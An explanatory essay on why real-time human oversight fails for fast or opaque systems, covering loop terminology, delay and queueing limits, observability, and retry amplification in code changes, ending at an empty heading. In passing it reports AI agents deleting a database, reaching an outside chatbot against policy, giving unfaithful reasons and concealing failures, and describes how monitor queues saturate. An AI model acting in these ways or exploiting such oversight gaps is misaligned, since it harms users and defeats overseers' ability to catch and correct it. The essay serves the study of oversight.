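# Why real-time human oversight fails for fast or opaque systems

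## What real-time human oversight means and what it requires

Human oversight means having a person watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Factories, hospitals and airlines have relied on it for decades, and it is now one of the most common answers to the risks of artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that an organisation has to deliberately assign someone, called the overseer, to monitor the system and intervene when the risks call for it.

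Real-time human oversight requires a person to notice a fault while the system is running, work out what it means and act before it does damage. As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might act too fast for its operators to stop it in time. The overseer may also understand the system too poorly to recognize an error, even when it is visible.

### In, on and out of the loop

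Engineers and lawyers usually describe the person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A human is in the loop when the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and no person can intervene. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, sorted armed robots this way, by whether they fire only on a human command, while supervised by an operator who can override them, or with no human input.

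A single car can combine all of these arrangements. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes an automated vehicle that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, which puts the driver in the loop for lane changes. It chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency it brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to correct it, so the driver is out of the loop while it brakes.

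Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The process cannot pass the gate until someone opens it, whereas it keeps running until someone throws the switch. They find the same difference between two adjacent levels of a well-known automation scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. An overseer who hesitates therefore delays the action at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6.

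A coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software and runs commands over many steps, can work under any of these arrangements. It may ask for permission before each command, run without asking while a developer watches the screen, ready to stop it, or work overnight with nobody watching.

Writers disagree about what "on the loop" means, and some of the meanings involve very little watching. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that writers on military, aviation and vehicle systems usually mean that a person could intervene but need not. In 2019 the European Union's expert group on AI defined the phrase more broadly, as the ability to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor its operation, a definition reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) uses it for developers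 who build and improve a coding agent's harness, which is the specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that steer the agent. When the agent produces bad code, these developers change the harness instead of fixing the code, as a developer in the loop would. This may well be a better use of their time, but it is closer to design than to supervision.

Wilson and colleagues think writers should use the "in the loop" metaphor far more sparingly. In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop means giving them information, but in engineering, a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. A company can therefore advertise a human in the loop and let customers assume that person has control when they only receive information. Human Rights Watch dealt with a similar problem in 2012, when it classed some weapons with a human "on the loop" as fully autonomous because the supervision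 was too limited to count.

### Control and oversight

Safeguards can also be divided by purpose. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how writers on management and AI policy used "control" and "oversight", found a good deal of confusion, and proposed a distinction. Control is operational and is meant to prevent failures before or while the system runs. Examples are a programmed limit, a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where software can do little damage), a mathematical proof that a program has some property, and a person whose approval the system needs. Oversight detects failures, corrects them, or gives people a reason to avoid them next time. Much of it happens afterwards or at the level of management and policy.

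Oversight can be active or passive. In active oversight, a person monitors the system in real time and intervenes or repairs failures. In passive oversight, no person watches continuously. For example, a bank may reverse a fraudulent payment after discovering it, or a public body may let people appeal an automated decision to a human reviewer. Accident reports and legal liability are also forms of passive oversight. They come too late for the accident in question, but reports inform others and liability makes carelessness expensive. Manheim and Homewood even include automatic anomaly detection, because the person is busy elsewhere until the alarm sounds. Passive oversight depends on somebody eventually finding the failure, and they can correct it only if the harm can be reversed without excessive expense or effort.

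The categories overlap. Someone who watches a machine and then presses its stop button has moved from oversight to control within a second, and Manheim and Homewood accept that oversight can prevent a failure only where the overseer has some control. They also concede that the label depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of a production line may count as an outside check on the line, or as the human in the loop of a larger system that includes both the line and the inspector. The choice hardly matters here, because the inspector has the same few seconds to look at each item either way.

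### Enough time and enough understanding

Manheim and Homewood set two conditions for active oversight. The overseer must understand the system and its outputs, and must be able to intervene before the system's decisions cause harm.

The condition about time is that oversight can succeed only if response time is shorter than time to harm. Time to harm runs from the first observable sign of a fault to irreversible harm. Response time is how long the overseer needs to notice the sign, understand it, decide and act, plus how long the intervention takes to work. A fast machine can still meet this condition. If a program misfiles ten thousand invoices in a second but nobody will pay them until Friday, the overseer has plenty of time to respond.

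Manheim and Homewood use a car's fuel injection as an example of a system that people cannot oversee in real time. In a four-stroke engine turning at 3,000 revolutions a minute, each cylinder needs fuel 25 times a second, too often for a driver to check each dose. Engineers instead rely on advance limits, which are constraints set before the system runs. They understand the process well enough to work out what the controller may do, and they build those limits into it. Real-time oversight is then unnecessary, as long as the system is simple enough for someone to specify every situation in which the limits have to hold.

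When a language model changes code in complex software, the overseer may have enough time but lack understanding. A developer can study a proposed change for an hour, but its effects can reach parts of the program that the developer does not have in view. Manheim and Homewood observe that even the people actively developing a system very often do not understand these effects, and if the original developers have moved on, there may be nobody left to ask. Such software is opaque, meaning that the overseer cannot predict or explain its behaviour or effects well enough to recognise an error. Opacity depends on the overseer, so a change that is clear to the program's long-standing maintainer may be opaque to a new colleague.

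Manheim and Homewood allow that tests or formal proofs can still check such code, but they call real-time oversight of the changes "not meaningful". That is too strong as a general claim. They offer the case as an illustration, without data, and programmers do find mistakes by reading one another's work. Some changes, such as a corrected spelling in an error message, are easy for anyone to review. A more defensible claim is that nobody should count on a reviewer to catch errors in changes whose effects the reviewer cannot trace. We would need evidence to know how many changes are like that.

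Putting the overseer in the loop, so that nothing happens until they approve, solves the time problem, at least on paper, but not the problem of understanding. An overseer who cannot tell a safe command from a dangerous one gains little from being consulted beforehand. The time problem can also return when there is too much to review. Morris points out that agents generate code faster than people can inspect it, so a developer who insists on reading every line becomes a bottleneck and is then under some pressure to read less.

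### What else an overseer needs

A person may have enough time and understanding to oversee a system and still fail. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this may require a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, the overseer may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem. A stop button that does not work provides only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

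Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation for the task, even if that knowledge is imperfect. The overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose a course of action and follow through on it. Lack of sleep or boredom can take it away. Supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, for example, can be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar et al., 2025), which studies how an attacker might subvert the overseer, adds the case of a person acting under threat.

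The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer must want to reduce the risk. Conflicting roles are a more common obstacle than outright malice. For example, a personnel manager's duty to recruit the best candidates may conflict with their duty to guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them.

Causal power and epistemic access correspond closely to the conditions in Manheim and Homewood, and time pressure can weaken both. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn what is wrong, and one with only a split second to override the system may be unable to press the button in time. Self-control and intentions depend more on the person and the job, so a slower and clearer system would still not guarantee good oversight.

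Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of nuclear attack was a false alarm, is the usual example of someone equipped to oversee a system in real time. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), credit his success to his grasp of the limits of machine analysis and to the 30 minutes he had to decide, whereas present-day automated systems decide in milliseconds. They suspect that policymakers adopted the phrase "on the loop" to move people further away from such systems. Petrov's case shows how much effective oversight requires, though a single success cannot show how often other officers would have done as well.

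Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so an effective overseer is one who is effective enough for the setting. They don't say how much is enough, which anyone approving a particular arrangement needs to know. They require causal power, epistemic access and self-control for moral responsibility as well as for effectiveness, so an overseer who could not have recognised the error, or could not have acted in time, is not responsible for failing to prevent it. Organisations do not always see it that way. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, and then serve as scapegoats. Baum and Laux make the related point that someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging any of them is in the loop but is not overseeing anything.

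### What the claim covers

Real-time oversight fails as a safeguard if the response time exceeds the time to harm, or if the overseer cannot recognise an error in what the system does. "Fails" here means that nobody can count on the overseer to prevent the harm. The overseer may still catch some errors, because some are obvious and some are slow to cause harm.

The claim covers only real-time oversight, not other forms of human responsibility. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a developer retraining a model after seeing its performance slip over many cases. They add a compliance layer, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. Speed and opacity can make these jobs harder too, but the people doing them do not have to correct an individual fault as it happens.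 The same is largely true of people who set limits in advance. Someone can adjust the sensitivity of the automated car's emergency braking beforehand, even though nobody can correct the braking as it happens. Baum and Laux suggest that such advance control may remain workable for AI agents that are too fast or too opaque to supervise as they act, but they leave the full argument for later work.

Limits set in advance may not be enough where a person cannot monitor a system in real time. Manheim and Homewood are hopeful about limited and well-understood systems, but they doubt that control or oversight is even a viable strategy for many of the autonomous systems that developers propose to build. If a system is both too fast to monitor and too poorly understood for anyone to write adequate limits, the question is whether to deploy it at all.

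Evidence on the claim comes from theoretical work on delay and opacity, experiments with people who monitor machines or approve AI agents' work, accident investigations, and records of coding agents in everyday use. Safety standards and AI laws provide a different kind of evidence, because they show how much engineers and legislators have been willing to rely on human safeguards.

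## Why delay defeats intervention in fast systems

The theoretical case begins with Wiener (1960), who argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine may finish its task long before people understand it. He was answering the common belief that, because a machine can only do what its makers have put into it, they can step in and change its course at any time. Wiener accepted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but warned that their criticism of what it did "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

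An off switch does not solve this problem, because a person needs information to know when to use it. Wiener compared the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has working muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. Similarly, someone who cannot keep up with the data a machine is acting on may not know to turn it off until it is too late.

Wiener's main technical evidence came from draughts programs that learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programs showed that people can lose track of a machine's strategy, but nobody had measured how well people intervene. His argument compares how fast machines act with how fast people can respond, and AI developers still make it. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the United Nations Security Council that AI could advance too quickly for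 people to keep track of it or step in.

### Where the time goes

Response time is a sum, so the condition that it must be shorter than the time to harm becomes:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + taking effect < time to harm

Wiener's example was a driver who reacts too late and runs into a wall. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice an obstacle and reach the brake travels 45 metres in that time. If a wall appears out of the fog 40 metres ahead, the car hits it at full speed. Better brakes would make no difference, because they shorten only the distance the car travels after the driver starts braking.

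Stopping a misbehaving AI agent can take much longer than detecting the misbehaviour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, splits the response into three lags: from the agent's action to an automated monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. It illustrates these with an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Understanding the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the run therefore took roughly nine-tenths of the time, and a faster alarm would have saved little. Whether the response was too slow also depends on what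 the agent could have done in the meantime.

An average response time can also be misleading. Suppose an overseer usually responds within ten seconds but takes 30 seconds one time in 20. If harm occurs after 20 seconds, the average response is fast enough, but the safeguard still fails one time in 20. Some safety standards therefore allow designers to rely on operators only when the operators have a specified minimum time to respond.

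Time to harm is measured from the first observable sign of a fault, so it can be zero. One coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. In such a case, the first sign anyone notices may be that the data is gone.

### Corrections that arrive late

Much supervision consists of continual adjustment, such as steering a vehicle or changing the flow of a chemical, rather than a single act like pressing a stop button. Delay can cause these adjustments to create problems of their own. For example, someone using a shower that responds slowly may keep turning up the heat because the water is still cold, then be scalded when the hot water arrives.

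Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system near a desired state, gives exact limits for simple cases. Let x be the deviation from the desired value, and suppose that the overseer pushes it back at a rate of k times its size. With k at 0.5 per second, a deviation of ten units shrinks at five units a second. If the overseer is acting on what x was τ seconds ago, the equation is:

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

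The deviation dies away only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. Above that limit, each correction overshoots by more than the last. At the limit, the deviation oscillates forever, and each cycle lasts four times the delay. The correction then lags the deviation by a quarter of a cycle, so the overseer pushes hardest when the deviation is zero and no correction is needed.

A slow overseer can stay within this limit by correcting gently. With a delay of two seconds, k has to be below about 0.79 per second. Gentle correction is good enough if the deviation stays the same size until someone deals with it, but many faults grow. If the deviation grows by itself at a rate a, the equation becomes:

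dx/dt = a x(t) − k x(t − τ)

Now k must be larger than a, or the fault grows faster than the correction reduces it, but still small enough to avoid the growing swings. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, analyse this equation before turning to more complicated systems. The longest delay at which a given k still works is arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²). This is always less than 1/a, so no k works once aτ reaches 1. Setting a to zero recovers the π/2 limit.

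With a two-second delay, an overseer can control a fault only if its growth rate a is below 0.5 per second, which means that it takes more than about 1.4 seconds (0.69/0.5) to double. If the fault doubles faster than this, no strength of correction will control it. Even if it doubles only every two seconds, the correction strength k must be between about 0.35 and 0.58 per second to keep it under control.

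These limits apply to corrections made in proportion to the deviation. Real overseers have other options, such as a stop button that can end the growth immediately, but the fault still grows while the overseer reaches for the button. In two seconds, a fault that doubles every 1.4 seconds grows to about 2.7 times its original size, and one that doubles every 0.2 seconds grows to 1,024 times.

The overseer can also act on a forecast. Kunisch and Rodrigues base each correction on a prediction of the system's state when the correction takes effect. They prove that this can overcome the delay for a class of equations that includes those for the spread of heat, and test the method in simulations. Drivers do something similar when they brake before a bend. But the method needs a known delay and a good model of the system, so it offers little help to an overseer who cannot predict what the system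 will do next.

### Too many decisions for the people available

So far the overseer has had one fault to deal with and nothing else to do. Someone supervising AI agents may have many requests waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which concerns AI output in fields where errors are very costly, gives a simple condition for proper review:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time one careful review takes, and C is the reviewing time available. Suppose a company has ten coding agents that each ask for approval once a minute, and reading a request carefully takes 30 seconds. Each minute's requests take five minutes to read, so the company needs five people who do nothing else and never take a break.

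Even five reviewers would not be enough in practice. They could keep up only if requests arrived at regular intervals and all took the same time to read. Real requests come in bunches and vary widely in length, so a queue forms.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review as a queue of this kind. They define the load, ρ, as the share of the reviewers' capacity that incoming work uses up. If ρ is 1 or more, the queue grows without limit. If it is lower, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), multiplied by the average review time and by a factor that rises as review times become more variable. Take one reviewer who needs 30 seconds per request on average, with a standard deviation that is also 30 seconds, and requests that arrive at random. The formula gives the following waits:

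| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait before review begins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 99% | about 50 minutes |

Waits rise so steeply because a reviewer can clear a backlog only in spare time. Someone who is busy half the time and falls ten minutes behind will catch up in about 20 minutes. At 95% load, catching up takes 200 minutes, and another burst of requests will probably arrive before then. A manager who keeps reviewers constantly busy therefore makes urgent problems wait. When the queue consists of alarms about actions already under way, the whole wait adds to the response time.

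Reviewers can shorten the queue by reading less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this is rational in their model, because every extra minute spent on one item delays all the others. As the queue grows, the reviewer lets more low-risk and medium-risk items through unread and spends less time on the rest. The model assumes that longer reading catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and that some errors survive any amount of reading. In an invented example, 20% of items contain an error before review, 12% after 30 seconds of reading, 8% after a minute and 6% after 90 seconds, and the share never falls below 4%. Cutting the reading time from a minute to 30 seconds would then let through 50% more items with errors.

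This is a deduction from assumptions, but some evidence suggests that real reviewers behave the same way. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Examining a patent is much slower than approving a command, so the finding is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

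Figures from Anthropic suggest that AI agents already produce more work than people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Automated monitors do most of the safety review. They flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of these after automatic filtering, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

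That ratio need not be a failure, since many flags may be trivial or false. The danger is a sudden surge of real ones. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags for people to review. At 50 a week, this would take nearly two years. They accept that staff would work faster in an emergency, but doubt that it would be fast enough, especially if the agents kept acting and triggering more flags. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this general condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly goes wrong. Reviewers are still present and approvals still come through, so a manager may have no reason to suspect that anything has changed.

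### Races and waits

Whether a delay holds up the system or lets it proceed depends on whether the person is in the loop or on it. A human on the loop has to intervene before the system acts, so hesitation has the same result as consent. An overseer who sees something odd then has to choose between stopping the system on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence that may come too late.

When a system waits for a person to approve each action, the person does not have to keep up with it, but the system can run only as fast as the person reviews. A program that could carry out 1,000 actions in one second would take more than eight hours if a person spent 30 seconds on each. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that sessions with its Claude model are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. If an agent could do the same work without that input, the session would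 finish about five times as fast.

They expect this gap to put strong pressure on companies to remove the person. They base this on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. When machines do half of the work, a slow human step is one of several sources of delay. When they do nearly all of it, the human step takes up most of the remaining time, and a company that keeps it may fall behind a competitor that does not. This is a prediction about incentives, and companies could resist the pressure, or the law could stop them from removing the person. Still, it explains why an approval step that makes little difference to the total time when a company introduces it may later put the company at a disadvantage, even if the rule stays the same.

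A common compromise is to approve actions in batches, so a person reads a hundred-step plan and approves it once. This saves a great deal of time, but after approval the person is back on the loop for all hundred steps and has to intervene in time if step 40 goes wrong.

Waiting for human approval can also be dangerous in itself. A car that asked its driver for permission before an emergency stop would hit the obstacle while the driver was deciding. Requiring approval would make such a system more dangerous, so its designers have to rely on what they decided beforehand.

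### How faults spread

The time to harm depends on a machine's surroundings as well as the machine itself. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called systems "tightly coupled" when one part affects the next quickly and with little slack. Their steps must follow a fixed order, the process cannot pause halfway, and there are few spare supplies or alternative methods. Dams and nuclear power stations are tightly coupled, while a university is loosely coupled because one department can cancel a lecture or go a term without a head and the others can still function.

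Slack between the steps of a process gives people time to intervene. If a chemical plant keeps a tank with 20 minutes' supply between two stages, operators have 20 minutes to deal with a failure in the first stage before the second runs dry. An engineer who removes the tank to save money also removes those 20 minutes, even if both stages run at the same speed as before. In software, a delay between approving a change and releasing it to every customer also gives people time to catch a fault. When a company releases each change automatically to all of its servers, a faulty one can reach every server before the first customer complains.

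Tight coupling can also make faults spread too fast for delayed correction to contain. If each faulty computer makes one more computer faulty every second, the number of faulty machines doubles every second. The overseer in the earlier example, who was two seconds behind, could not contain this by repairing machines in proportion to the number last seen to be faulty, and would have to disconnect the whole network.

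Perrow was most worried about systems that have both tight coupling and complex interactions, where faults in separate parts combine in ways nobody has foreseen. Operators need to investigate and improvise when interactions are complex, but tight coupling leaves them no time for this, so they have to carry out a prepared response at once. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully satisfy both demands. Training people to follow a drill in the first minutes and investigate afterwards may ease the conflict, but a drill works only for faults that someone has foreseen, which excludes the interactions that most worried Perrow.

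### Fast systems whose errors are slow to hurt

A critic of the speed argument can reply that a fast system does not necessarily cause harm just as fast. A bank's computers may process thousands of payments a second, far too many for anyone to watch, but Manheim and Homewood note that banks can reverse some fraudulent payments afterwards. If the bank has a day to reverse a payment, it does not matter that the payment took a few milliseconds.

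Control theory has a close parallel. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, a 2018 paper on how much delay a controller can tolerate, sets aside every system that is stable by itself. For such a system the tolerable delay is infinite, because disturbances die away even if the controller does nothing. A late overseer is a threat to safety only where errors grow or persist. (An overseer who makes strong corrections too late can still upset a system that would have settled down if left alone.)

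Whether human oversight can work depends on how soon an action causes harm, which can differ from one action to the next, so a system's speed alone is not a reason to reject oversight. When a coding agent rewrites a file under version control, people have days or weeks to find a mistake because the old version remains available. If the same agent, working at the same speed, sends customers' private data to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure.

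But reversibility has limits. A bank can recover a payment only until the recipient moves the money out of reach, so an action may be reversible for an hour and permanent after that. Corrections also take time, often from the same people who do the reviewing. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every error that escapes review may return as extra work. Suppose a review takes 30 seconds and one item in 20 comes back with a problem that takes 20 minutes to fix. The repairs add an average of 60 seconds per item, which triples the workload, so the ten agents that seemed to need five reviewers would need 15.

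Above all, somebody has to discover the error while they can still undo it. Manheim and Homewood warn that a system's own effects can hide its mistakes. In predictive policing, for example, if software sends more patrols to a district, the police will record more crime there, and the figures will appear to confirm the prediction. Wiener also described a case of slow harm, in which the owner of an automated bottle factory sets it to maximise production and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles. Production should have stopped six months earlier, and the bottles were in plain sight, but the owner did not recognise in time that they were a sign of a problem.

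## Why watching an opaque system does not reveal its errors

An overseer with unlimited time can still miss an error, because recognising one requires a standard of correct behaviour and a view of the part of the system where the error would show. Wiener's factory owner could see every bottle but had no standard for how many were too many. An auditor who knows what fraud looks like may still miss it if they never see the ledger that contains it.

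### Hidden states

Control theory gives a precise account of what an overseer can see. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes a system's state as the least information about its past needed to predict how that past will affect its future. A system is observable if someone can work out its state from its measured outputs. It is controllable if they can use its inputs to move it from any state to any other in a finite time.

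Imagine a barge with a water tank on each side. One gauge shows the total amount of water, and one tap fills both tanks equally. A pipe joins the tanks, so when the barge leans, water runs to the lower side and makes it lean further. Let S be the total, D the difference between the tanks and u the rate at which the tap fills each tank:

dS/dt = 2u

dD/dt = aD

gauge reading = S

The gauge reading does not depend on the difference D. If a is 0.1 per minute, the difference doubles about every seven minutes, so an imbalance of one litre grows to about 1,000 litres in 70 minutes. With the tap closed, the gauge stays steady throughout. Watching it for longer or buying a more accurate one would not help the operator, because the difference is unobservable. It is also uncontrollable, because the tap adds the same amount to both sides. A second gauge, on one of the tanks, would make the imbalance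 observable, but the operator would still need a pump between the tanks to correct it.

In *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, Gilbert (1963) calls this kind of unseen growth a hidden instability and warns that it can physically damage a system. Gilbert also shows that checking the parts separately is not enough. When one system feeds another, the whole is observable only if both parts are, and even then it may not be.

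Even a complete record of a system's behaviour may leave the overseer unsure whether it is stable. Kalman proved that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both observable and controllable. When a system's rules change over time, a stable system and an unstable one can sometimes produce the same responses.

These theorems apply to linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes, and Kalman wrote that nothing was yet known about the nonlinear case. Most software is nonlinear, so the theorems apply to it only by analogy. They also assume that someone knows the system's equations, which the overseer of an AI system usually does not. For AI, the nearest equivalent of observability is monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines this as how well people can tell,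 from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

### Mechanism, reasons and consequences

A coding agent can be opaque in its mechanism, its reasons or its consequences. Its mechanism is a neural network, which multiplies and adds enormous quantities of numbers. An overseer could inspect every number and still not know what the agent will do next.

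An agent can explain its reasons in plain language, but the explanation may be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. It also cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do.

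The consequences of an action can be opaque even when the action is easy to read. Anyone can understand a command that deletes a folder, but it may be very hard to find out whether another program still needs that folder. This problem would remain even if researchers understood the agent's network completely and its explanations were always accurate.

### A harmless change made three times

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable services, contains a good example of opaque consequences. A service has three layers above a database: the page in the user's browser, a frontend server and a backend server. Suppose that requests sometimes fail because of brief network faults, and that a developer asks a coding agent to make each layer more reliable. In three separate changes, the agent adds a loop like this one:

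```python
for attempt in range(4):
    try:
        return next_layer.fetch(request)
    except TemporaryError:
        pass
raise TemporaryError("no success after four attempts")
```

The layer tries a request up to four times, then reports the failure to the layer above. Retrying is a common remedy for brief faults. To test it, the developer replaces the next layer with a stand-in that fails once and then works, and the request succeeds. A second test uses a stand-in that always fails, and the layer correctly stops after four attempts. All three changes pass both tests.

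Suppose the database stops answering. The backend tries it four times, then reports a failure to the frontend. The frontend calls the backend up to four times, for a total of 16 attempts. The browser also sends its request up to four times, so one user request can lead to 64 attempts to reach the database.

The multiplication of retries across layers is almost invisible on an ordinary day, when few database attempts fail. Suppose each attempt fails independently with probability p, and nothing else in the service fails. A request continues until it succeeds or has used all N attempts, where N is 4 if one layer retries and 64 if all three do. The average number of attempts is then (1 − pᴺ)/(1 − p).

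| Share of database attempts that fail | Average attempts, one layer retrying | Average attempts, three layers retrying |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

Someone watching the live traffic could not tell the two designs apart until the database was in serious trouble and least able to handle the extra load.

The figure of 64 is an upper limit that a real service may not reach. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five services that each made up to three retries. In the worst scenario, their formula allowed for 10.3 times the normal load, but the simulated load rose only 1.34 times, mainly because full queues rejected requests. Retries still lowered the share of requests that succeeded, from 55.4% without retries to 41.5%.

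A reviewer who reads one of the three changes cannot see the loops in the other layers. The last line of the loop also matters, because if the backend reported an error that the layers above did not treat as temporary, they would give up at once and the total would stay at four. Google recommends a separate error for overload for this reason. So whether a loop in the browser is dangerous depends on how the backend labels its failures, and another team may maintain the backend.

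An experienced engineer who knew the whole service might well catch the problem. The Amazon Web Services guide *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends retrying at a single point in most such stacks, because three tries at each of five layers can multiply the load by 243. But the reviewer would need to know about the other layers, and they can't learn about them by rereading the change.

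Engineers also make this mistake without any help from AI. Mehan and Saluja searched 200 popular Python projects and found retry code in 23, none of which coordinated retries between services. (Their search missed many hand-written loops, so retries are probably much more common than that.)

### What would reveal the problem

A load test could reveal the multiplication if it ran all three real layers and made the database fail. With a healthy database, even a heavy load test might show nothing unusual. Google advises engineers to increase the load on components until they break, then check whether they recover when the load returns to normal. It also suggests causing failures in a small part of the live service, which is more realistic but may inconvenience users.

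Recovery needs a separate test because retries can keep an outage going after its original cause is gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* examines 22 such failures at 11 organisations and attributes at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to them. These failures are hard to diagnose as they happen. Google warns that engineers may mistake a surge of retries for a symptom of the outage when it is making the outage worse.

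*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients give up on a request after five seconds and retry up to five times. In a simulation, the load rises to 15 a second for ten minutes and then returns to five. The server recovers if it has room for 35 waiting requests, but with room for 150 it stays overloaded for the remaining half hour.

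At ten requests a second, a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear. By then the clients have given up, so the server works on requests that nobody is waiting for. Clients can retry each abandoned request five times, so five new requests a second can become 30. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, within the clients' limit. A longer queue sounds safer, and to see the problem with a change from 35 to 150, a reviewer would have to connect it with a timeout and a retry rule set elsewhere.

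Isaacs and colleagues argue that engineers cannot find such weaknesses by testing alone, because there are too many combinations of settings. The researchers start with a mathematical model of the whole system, which identifies dangerous settings in seconds. They check these in a simulation that takes minutes and an emulation that takes hours before stress-testing the real service. The models leave things out, and in one comparison the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher in the emulation than in the simulation.

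A formal proof could go further and show that no user request causes more than, say, four database attempts, no matter what fails. But someone has to think of that limit, write it down and describe all three layers accurately. The original reviewer may have had no such limit to check against, because nobody had decided how many attempts were too many.

### When watching code changes still helps

The retry example supports Manheim and Homewood's claim that real-time oversight of code changes is not meaningful, because someone watching the agent would see it write correct code three times. But the example also counts against unit tests, one of the alternatives they mention. Unit tests check small pieces of a program separately, and all three changes passed them. Any check, whether by a person or a program, has to cover the interaction between the layers to find the problem.

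Watching can reveal errors when a change is small, local and well specified, even if it is more than a spelling correction. Suppose an agent writes a function that adds 20% tax to a price and rounds the result to the nearest penny. A reviewer knows that £10.00 should become £12.00, and if the function only returns a number, it can affect little else. Someone reading the code as the agent writes it could easily notice a wrong tax rate.

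A change's length is a poor guide to whether a reviewer can judge it. The retry loop takes six lines, and the queue change alters one number. It is more useful to ask what else the change can affect and whether the reviewer could have stated the right result before reading the code.

Manheim and Homewood also argue that further review can make up for human fallibility but not for a lack of understanding. This is true if all the reviewers lack the same knowledge, but a second reviewer who knows something different can help. A database engineer, for example, may recognise a danger that a web developer cannot see.

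Mitchell and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from similar premises. They argue that people have to assess agents while they run, because reviewing outputs misses errors and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. They also think current tools support this work badly. Real-time oversight may therefore be desirable where it is not yet feasible. A watcher who cannot judge the code can still notice that an agent is editing the wrong project. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers miss silent defects, which are errors that pass the available checks and give no visible sign.

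### Looking inside the model

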